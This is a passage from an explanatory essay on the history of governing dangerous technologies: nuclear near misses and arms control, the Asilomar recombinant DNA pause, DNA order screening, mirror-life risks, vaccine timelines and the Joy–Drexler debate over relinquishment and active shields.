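| International control of nuclear materials (Baruch Plan) | proposed 1946 | 1, never adopted |
| Locks ordered for US weapons assigned to NATO | 1962 | 17 |
| Direct link between Washington and Moscow | 1963 | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | signed 1968, in force 1970 | 23 to 25 |
| Treaty limiting missile defences | 1972 | 27 |

The danger has lasted longer than these delays suggest, because signing a treaty or ordering a lock does not protect most of the people at risk. Even now, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack.

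### Two near misses

On the night of 23 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that normally precede a detonation. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at the Sandia laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion, and that a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have bypassed it. The switch worked as designed, but it was a poor final safeguard against a multi-megaton explosion. Permissive action links address a different problem, because they are meant to stop people from using a weapon without authority.

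The second near miss was a false warning. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later told the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes the incident, that he had doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have held back. But relations were exceptionally tense that month, and if he had reported an attack, they would have had very little time to find the error.

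Time also mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A Soviet submarine captain, wrongly convinced that war had begun, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but an officer named Vasili Arkhipov persuaded him not to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the belief of Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American negotiations, that the United States would have chosen a far riskier course if forced to decide in 24 hours.

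### Why the delays were survivable

Nuclear weapons were slow to spread mainly because the material for them is hard to make. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Ord calculates that separating it took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. At its peak, the project employed a thousandth of the US population. Plutonium is easier to separate, but making it requires a nuclear reactor.

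This bottleneck also gave inspectors a material to count. Every civilian power reactor produces some plutonium in its fuel, but someone must chemically process the spent fuel before using the plutonium in a weapon. *Nuclear Weapon Risks Briefing* (2025) therefore treats auditing nuclear stockpiles as a crucial part of international safeguards. A treaty would have been far harder to verify if people could make nuclear weapons unnoticed in a garage, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment.

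The risk formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^(nL), helps show how much it mattered that few countries had nuclear weapons. Five had tested them by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. That makes 23 + 19 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 70 country-years of exposure. A technology available to a thousand actors would produce the same exposure in about 26 days. The yearly probability p may well be higher for a nuclear state than for an average laboratory, but a 23-year delay is tolerable only when n is very small.

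Scarcity did much less to limit how many weapons a rich country could build. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The protection scarcity offers is also not permanent. At the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord considers lasting control impossible because low-grade ore is so abundant. After the war, small teams also perfected the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the other methods. The necessary design changes were fairly minor, so the wartime programmes could probably have made them.

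### A defence that can add danger

In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that began the British bomb programme. They knew of no shelter that would protect people on a large scale, and argued that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be to threaten to use a similar one. This strategy, deterrence, works if each side expects that enough of the other's weapons would survive a surprise attack to make retaliation unbearable.

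Missile defence can weaken that expectation. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that stops 80% of incoming missiles. The defence is nearly useless against an all-out attack, because 200 missiles still get through. But if the country with the defence strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, only 100 are left to retaliate, and 20 get through. The other country may fear that its opponent would accept that damage in a crisis. It can respond by building more missiles, or by preparing to launch them as soon as it receives a satellite warning of an attack, which makes a false alarm like the one in 1983 much more dangerous.

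The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It limited each country to two defended sites, and they lowered the limit to one in 1974. The counterargument is that a modest defence could stop an accidental launch or an attack by a country with few missiles, and that the threat of retaliation gives no protection against a leader who is not deterred by it. The United States left the treaty in 2002, citing such threats.

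The historical evidence is mixed. Both countries added thousands of warheads while the treaty was in force, and Russian and American arsenals continued to shrink for years after it ended. But Vladimir Putin described several new nuclear weapons he presented in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. The danger depends on whether a defence looks capable of weakening retaliation, so one designed to stop a few North Korean missiles is less provocative than one intended to stop Russia's.

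That distinction has become more important. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, intended to protect the United States against attacks from major powers as well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two countries had already used the one extension the treaty allowed. China, whose arsenal is growing, was never a party. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

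### Is 80 years of survival evidence of safety?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Like humanity's much longer record of surviving natural risks, this is good evidence only against a high risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the probability of 80 years without one would have been less than 2%. At 1% a year it would have been about 45%, and at 0.1% it would have been 92%. The record is therefore consistent with a yearly risk of 1%, which would mean a 55% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years.

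People can easily mistake an upper limit on a risk for an estimate of it. Kent found this error in a safety argument for a particle collider. Some people feared that the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists used astronomical observations to argue that the risk was below 2 in 100 million each decade, and added that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were just under their limit, running the collider for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the planet.

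Another weakness of survival as evidence is that only survivors can examine the record. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, they will find no such war in it, however large the risk was. The collider physicists could partly avoid this problem by looking at the Moon. Cosmic rays have been striking it for 4.5 billion years without setting off the feared reaction, and if they had set it off, people on Earth could presumably still have existed to notice.

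This selection effect is a smaller problem for nuclear weapons than it first appears. The RAND study suggests that most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the absence of any nuclear war is evidence about how often such wars start. It is much weaker evidence about the chance that a war would end in extinction. Philosophers also disagree about how much the selection effect limits what we can infer. In an example by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

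*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies a rate of more than one nuclear close call per decade. If there had been eight, each with a 10% chance of leading to war, the probability of avoiding war every time would have been 0.9^8, or 43%. With a 1% chance each, it would have been 92%. The outcome is therefore unsurprising on either assumption. The number of close calls is also uncertain, because governments keep accidents secret. Jones's review of the Goldsboro accident became public only in 2013, 52 years after the bomber broke up.

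## Biotechnology: a research pause, screened DNA orders and a warning about mirror life

The scarcity of uranium and plutonium helped limit who could build nuclear weapons. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, because organisms copy themselves and anyone can store a genetic sequence as a computer file. Safeguards against dangerous organisms therefore have to rely on other controls. Since the 1970s, scientists have contained new organisms inside laboratories. Many companies that make DNA to order have also begun to check what their customers are buying. In 2024, a group of researchers went further and asked their colleagues not to build a kind of organism known as mirror life.

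### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they call recombinant DNA. The technique is useful because a bacterium that carries the foreign DNA copies it each time it divides. But the usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them harmful.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Robert Pollack, a colleague of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, worried that tumour genes from Berg's experiments might get into *E. coli* and put laboratory workers at risk. Berg had not planned to put the genes into bacteria, but he stopped because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. He had also noticed that many people entering the field were biochemists, who thought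 of viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits.

By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists throughout the world to postpone experiments that would give bacteria toxins or drug resistance they did not already have, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Cohen and Boyer both signed the letter, although they had as much to lose from a delay as anyone.

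The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because they had few experimental data. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolve the main questions. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the following year.

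That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the research could resume under strict conditions.

### Matching containment to risk

In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recommended that researchers estimate each experiment's risk and match the containment to it. Because the early estimates would be largely guesswork, they advised making the rules stricter at first and changing them as knowledge improved. They considered a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, too dangerous for any containment then available.

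In June 1976 the NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Negative air pressure, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out of it |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |

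There were also three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria unlikely to thrive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside. At the highest level, researchers had to confirm that the bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals. The physical and biological barriers reinforced each other, because an organism would have to escape from the building and then survive outside it.

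The NIH soon relaxed the rules. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, Johnson (1982) reports that by 1978 the original version had come to seem unnecessarily restrictive. A revision that year created a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, and a colleague proposed in April 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

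Experience supported these changes. No experiment with *E. coli* had caused harm by the time of the first revision, and according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, three decades of recombinant DNA research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen. Containment might explain this, but the research remained safe after the NIH had exempted most of it, which suggests that the danger was small to begin with. Asilomar is therefore only weak evidence that early safeguards prevent catastrophes. It more strongly supports the claim that they can place little burden on research, since the pause lasted about seven months and officials lifted most of the restrictions within five years of imposing them.

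### Why the pause held

Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine. Few laboratories had the necessary skills in 1974, and the NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects. Once there were guidelines, the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing money. The guidelines formally applied only to research the NIH funded, but other federal agencies soon adopted them.

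Private companies could have undermined the pause. Johnson describes most of industry as complying voluntarily, whereas the National Library of Medicine credits pressure from the Food and Drug Administration and other regulators. There were few companies to persuade, and they had little commercial reason to break the pause, because the technique had no practical application yet. The signatories of the 1974 letter had also asked only for a delay, and had named the meeting where it would be reconsidered.

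A similar pause would be much harder to arrange today. The general skill is now widespread, as Sotos's count of almost 180,000 regular authors suggests. These researchers work in many countries and have many different funders, so no single funder has the influence that the NIH had in 1974.

### What Asilomar left out

Some critics objected to who was making the decisions. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had a conflict of interest, because it would regulate research it also funded. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own contentious hearings on experiments at the local universities. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the field between 1976 and 1979, but none became law. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, preferred guidelines to legislation because he could revise them more easily. At first he had reservations about adding lay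 members to the advisory committee, but he later decided they had helped to calm the dispute.

Similar criticism continues today. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an article in *Science*, says Asilomar's legacy lies more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in its specific rules. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks the conference narrowed the debate. According to *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), the Ford School of Public Policy's summary of her argument, the conference reinforced the belief that only scientific experts should guide the rules and that physical risks matter most. The participants therefore failed to foresee later disputes about genetically modified crops, in which farmers and governments in poorer countries cared about patents and economic power as well as safety. This is a fair criticism of Asilomar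 as a general model for governing technology, but it matters less for catastrophic risk, where physical harm is the main concern.

A more serious omission was deliberate misuse, since containment does not stop someone who wants to release a pathogen. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* notes that the conference excluded biological weapons, partly because an international convention already banned them. In 1982 the NIH advisory committee declined to add its own ban on weapons work to the guidelines for the same reason. Yet the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme at the time.

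### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order, so these companies can check for misuse before they ship anything. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company usually compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Both checks are necessary because a match in the database doesn't prove bad intent. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones.

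Many large companies have screened orders voluntarily for years, at their own expense, while competing with companies that do not. In November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that makes screening compulsory for part of the American market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, sets out the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

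- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. These machines must not run any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

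The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with customers both inside and outside the policy may screen all of them, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is also easier to undo than a law because a future president can revise it. NIST will carry out its duties only if it has the money. Two bills in Congress could extend screening, and NTI wants legislators to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Major synthesis companies support legislation for the whole market, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported it in an open letter of June 2026.

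Other governments are further behind. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that ministers have been considering a change in the law. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a draft Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, so a buyer whom American companies refuse might still find a supplier abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about American rules, because many foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty if they have to screen to sell in the United States.

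Progress has been slow. Scientists reported the first virus made from synthetic DNA in 2002, and the US government issued its first voluntary screening guidance in 2010. The new policy comes fully into force in October 2027, 25 years after that first virus, which is about as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took to come into force after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, include having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, barely meeting both goals would leave 28% of suppliers without effective screening (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Because an attacker needs only one such supplier, Sentinel also wants to keep attackers uncertain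 about which suppliers might let an order through.

Screening also has to keep up with new technology. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI protein design had exposed gaps in screening software, and that developers had since partly closed them. Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation has promoted screening for years, concede that further advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and are prepared to give it lower priority if that happens.

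Information is even harder to control than DNA orders, which a supplier can refuse to ship. Rice University describes a large AI model of genetic sequences whose developers left out data on viruses that infect people. Within a month of its release, an outside user had added the missing data and published the result.

### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

A would-be attacker also needs practical skill, which people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. If AI systems can teach it, many more people might be able to make a pathogen. Several AI developers have set thresholds for biological capability because of this danger.

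AI systems do well on written biology tests, but these don't require anyone to handle cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial in a laboratory between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the Internet, and 76 to use only the Internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

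The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the Internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily have produced this difference, since one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

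The researchers had assumed that many more participants would succeed, with 18.8% of the Internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. But the models often gave wrong answers when the work required detailed analysis of sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

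The trial provides some reassurance about what a beginner could do with mid-2025 AI. It cannot rule out a larger effect from newer models, which have improved considerably, or from connecting AI to automated laboratory equipment. It also did not examine people who already have some training and can recognise a wrong answer. In other ways the test was easier than a real attempt, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to carry out the steps as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

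### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains only right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists make individual mirror molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

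Thirty-eight scientists argued in *Science* in December 2024 that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages at the same time. Some of them had hoped to build such organisms themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had worked towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks.

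Their main concern was that immune systems might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. Immune cells recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. They also cut up a microbe's proteins and display the fragments, which helps the body to produce antibodies. The enzymes that cut the proteins evolved to fit ordinary ones and would probably work badly on mirror ones. An infection might therefore grow with little resistance. The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria from the viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, so they might spread among animals and plants as well as people.

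One objection is that mirror bacteria might starve, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. The group replied that some nutrients have no handedness, and that there may be enough of these to live on. Another objection is that some defences, such as skin and stomach acid, do not depend on recognising shapes. These might slow an infection, but it is hard to say whether they would be enough. The whole argument is a prediction from the behaviour of molecules. The most direct way to test it would be to build the organism it warns against, and learning from a first failure is least acceptable in a case like this.

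The group judged that mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Some researchers saw that as a reason not to restrict anything yet. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, has argued against halting work on mirror molecules, which he regards as useful and very far from a living cell. The group had not called for a halt to that work, and had explicitly supported research on individual mirror molecules. The remaining dispute is over how far scientists may go in making the larger parts of a mirror cell, which could be useful for producing medicines but would also bring a complete organism closer.

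Institutions have responded faster than they did to the atomic bomb or to synthetic DNA. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted an international conference on the risks in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms that year. These steps are not legally binding, but the conditions resemble those of 1974, because few laboratories could attempt the work and it would depend on large grants. Restraint would also sacrifice little, because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, not living mirror cells. Giving up mirror bacteria is much easier to justify than giving up whole areas of research, which the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 because he feared engineered pathogens.

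### Why a vaccine takes longer than a patch

If a pathogen spreads, the defence usually has to include a new vaccine or drug. The COVID-19 vaccines were by far the fastest ever developed, so their timetable shows roughly what is possible with a great deal of money and political support. The table shows how Moderna's vaccine was developed.

| Date | Step | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | Researchers settle the design, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public | 0 |
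| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 27 July 2020 | Large trial begins | 196 |
| 18 December 2020 | US regulator authorises emergency use | 340 |

Almost all of the 340 days went into testing the vaccine and making enough of it to test. The large trial had about 30,000 participants, half of whom received a placebo. To see whether the vaccine worked, the researchers had to wait for participants to catch the disease in ordinary life. The main analysis came after 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gave an efficacy of about 94% (1 − 11/185). Fewer than one participant in 150 had fallen ill by then. If the virus had been spreading more slowly, the trial would have taken longer.

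Making and distributing vaccines took longer than testing them. In November 2021, some 22 months after the design, about half of the world's people had still not received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. In the poorest countries, fewer than one person in ten had received a dose by the end of that year. Refusal also limited protection where vaccines were plentiful, and about a fifth of Americans never had a dose. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

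A software patch is much easier to develop and distribute than a vaccine. A company can test a patch on thousands of machines overnight, copy it at almost no cost and withdraw it if it causes problems. A vaccine goes into healthy people and cannot be removed, so regulators reasonably demand strong evidence of safety. Someone then has to make each dose, keep it cold and persuade a person to take it. Some machines go unpatched for years, but that delay comes from how people manage them, not from the time it takes to copy the software.

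Sotos treats it as a truism that defensive technology lags behind offensive technology. He also cites a more general argument by Cooper, based on a theorem about computer viruses, that no medical treatment could stop every possible self-replicating invader. Sotos leaves open whether the theorem applies to living things. Even if it does, it rules out only a universal remedy, and doctors need a remedy only for the pathogen that is spreading. The COVID-19 vaccines suggest that the harder problem is delivering that remedy in time.

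Preparation can shorten the delay. Moderna's design took two days because scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and vaccines of the same type. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Meeting that target for Covid-19 would have brought authorisation forward by about eight months, but would have done less to speed up the distribution of billions of doses. Other defences can be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen is. Stockpiled respirators and better ventilation, for instance, reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including new ones.

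### Advice without money

Governments had received plenty of advice to prepare. In September 2019, three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, an expert board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his team had manufactured a vaccine by 2016 against SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, but could not raise the money for human trials. Nobody knows whether that vaccine would have worked against COVID-19, but trials would have given researchers a head start.

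The pandemic did little to change this pattern. In 2021 an independent panel advising the G20 called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international spending on preparedness. The fund the World Bank created the following year began with about $2 billion in total. The Biden administration proposed a $65 billion American programme over seven to ten years, but Congress never approved anything close to that.

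Expert panels tend to ask for more money for their own field, so the full sums may not have been justified. Even so, the potential savings are large. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024, enough to pay for the G20 panel's proposal for 920 years. But the current government is certain to bear the costs of preparing, while the benefits may come decades later or go unnoticed because an outbreak stays small.

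Even successful defences can lose their funding. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Moderna had designed a vaccine of this type in two days. The department argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections, and said it would move the money to other kinds of vaccine.

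## Joy and Kurzweil in 2000: give up the technology or build its defences

Defences against pandemics are slow to build and hard to fund. An alternative is not to develop the most dangerous technologies at all. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for this in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of Wired. Six months later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that people should give up only narrow kinds of research and build defences against the remaining dangers.

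Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about what to do, but both took the dangers seriously. Joy began to worry in 1998, when Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book about intelligent machines. Kurzweil often defended Joy against critics who thought the dangers were technically impossible.

### Why Joy thought the new technologies were different

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. By nanotechnology he meant mainly machines that could build things atom by atom. He thought the biggest difference from nuclear weapons was that the products of these technologies could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but something that copies itself every hour could become almost 17 million copies (2^24) within a day if nothing limited it.

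Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and, at least for a time, closely guarded information. Joy expected that individuals and small groups could misuse the newer technologies without rare materials or large facilities, because "knowledge alone" would be enough. In the risk formula given earlier, n, the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, would then become very large. He also noted that companies, not government laboratories, were doing most of the research, and that nobody profits from publicising the dangers.

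Joy's main fear about genetic engineering was a new plague, released by accident or on purpose. With nanotechnology, he feared "grey goo", tiny machines that consume living things to make more of themselves. He thought the breakthrough to atom-by-atom manufacturing was quite likely within 20 years. He also thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030, and that they might then build improved copies of themselves.

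Joy was too confident about nanotechnology, since nobody has yet built the kind of general-purpose machine he expected by 2020. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that the term also covers products such as carbon nanotubes, which do not allow programmable manufacturing of large objects. Knowledge alone is not enough in biology either, as most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues found. But Joy was right that biology is more accessible than nuclear weapons, because biological skills and equipment are much easier to obtain than enriched uranium.

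### Drexler's active shields

The engineer Eric Drexler had already proposed building defences against self-copying machines in *Engines Of Creation* (1986). He described "assemblers", molecular machines that could make almost anything, including more assemblers, and saw that someone might build dangerous ones, which he called replicators. His defence was "active shields", automated systems of tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria.

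Drexler wanted shields in place before anyone released a dangerous replicator, but he thought such replicators would become possible first. Assemblers would build the shields, and anyone with assemblers could build a replicator sooner, because a replicator is much simpler than a system that can stop it. He compared the replicator to a bacterium and the shield to an immune system. Designing shields in advance would help, but there would still be a period without protection.

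He therefore proposed several ways to contain the technology until the shields were ready:

- **Built-in limits.** Designers could give assemblers a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- **Sealed laboratories.** Researchers could experiment inside a thumb-sized device with a work space no wider than a human hair. Any attempt to open it would set off a charge that destroyed the contents.
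- **Less reason to compete.** The group that first developed assemblers could share safe, limited versions, so that others had less to gain by developing their own.
- **Secrecy.** The same group could destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers.

Drexler saw the last two measures as ways to gain time, since he thought others would eventually succeed. Meanwhile, engineers would compete in sealed laboratories, some designing replicators and others shields. They would then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. If automated design systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human engineering.

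The plan's weak point is its reliance on the first group's lead. Drexler assumed that this group would have overwhelming military superiority and would probably use it to stop rivals from catching up, so the shields would face only attackers working in secret with limited resources. He acknowledged that this would be disastrous if an oppressive state developed assemblers first. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and spies helped end it. A group developing assemblers might have even less time, since Drexler believed that with technology this fast, a lag of a single day could be fatal.

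### Could the shield be worse than the threat?

Joy rejected active shields. He argued that a shield might destroy the living world it was supposed to protect, much as the body's defences attack the body in an autoimmune disease. He thought that shields against engineered organisms and robots had similar problems, and that nobody could build them in time.

Joy asserted that nothing could prevent such a malfunction, but did not explain why the built-in limits proposed for assemblers would not work for shields. Shields do pose a real difficulty, however, because they have to recognise threats that their designers have never seen. A shield that attacks only close matches to known replicators will miss new designs, while one that attacks anything unfamiliar may destroy harmless organisms, so reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

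In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), Kurzweil responds to Joy that people would soon die without an immune system, even though it also causes autoimmune disease. The comparison supports having some defence, but immune systems improved over many generations because each failure harmed only one person and evolution favoured the versions that worked. A shield covering the whole planet could not improve in this way, because its first serious malfunction might be unrecoverable. The tests in space that Drexler proposed would reduce this risk, but a test site could hardly reproduce every ecosystem on Earth.

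The blog article *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* suggests a safer design, in which factories under human control would mass-produce defensive machines that could not copy themselves. A factory could respond to a small outbreak by releasing huge numbers of these machines before the first replicators had finished reproducing. A fault in one machine could not multiply, although a flaw in the shared design would still affect all of them.

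It is also unclear how well shields would work against an intelligent enemy. In 1997 Bostrom asked an online mailing list whether anyone had studied their feasibility. Anders Sandberg (1997) answered that natural immune systems do a fairly good job but use considerable energy, and that shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his warnings about AI, wrote that shields might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would lose every time to replicators designed as weapons. Sandberg (1999) replied that he was working on an analysis, and that effective weapons and effective shields both seemed hard to build.

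Both views were little more than educated guesses. Freitas (2000) wrote in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a paper on how machines might consume the living world, that nobody had yet attempted a systematic assessment of the risks of molecular nanotechnology. Accidents came to seem less of a concern. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that an efficient molecular factory would not need self-copying machines, so manufacturers would have no reason to make anything that could replicate out of control. His argument does not address the risk of someone building a replicator on purpose.

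### What Joy wanted to give up

After ruling out shields, Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic option. He meant that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States had stopped developing them without waiting for other countries to do the same, and international conventions later banned biological weapons (1972) and chemical ones (1993). In his account, the American decision was practical. Such weapons would take enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so a country that pursued them would make itself less safe.

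Joy admitted that checking whether everyone was complying would be difficult. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, radioactivity is easy to measure, and inspectors can separate military from civilian nuclear work reasonably well. That division is less clear in genetic engineering and robotics, so inspectors would need unprecedented access to companies, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a strong ethical code and to report violations even at great personal risk.

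The precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention supports a narrower policy than Joy seemed to have in mind. The convention bans weapons but not the rest of biology, so countries could join without giving up medicine. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. Joy never said where to draw the line in nanotechnology or robotics, and he thought humanity would first have to agree on what it wanted. Drexler had doubted in 1986 that anyone could draw such a line, because ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to the dangerous technologies in small steps, each with its own medical, military or commercial benefits.

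### The case against a broad ban

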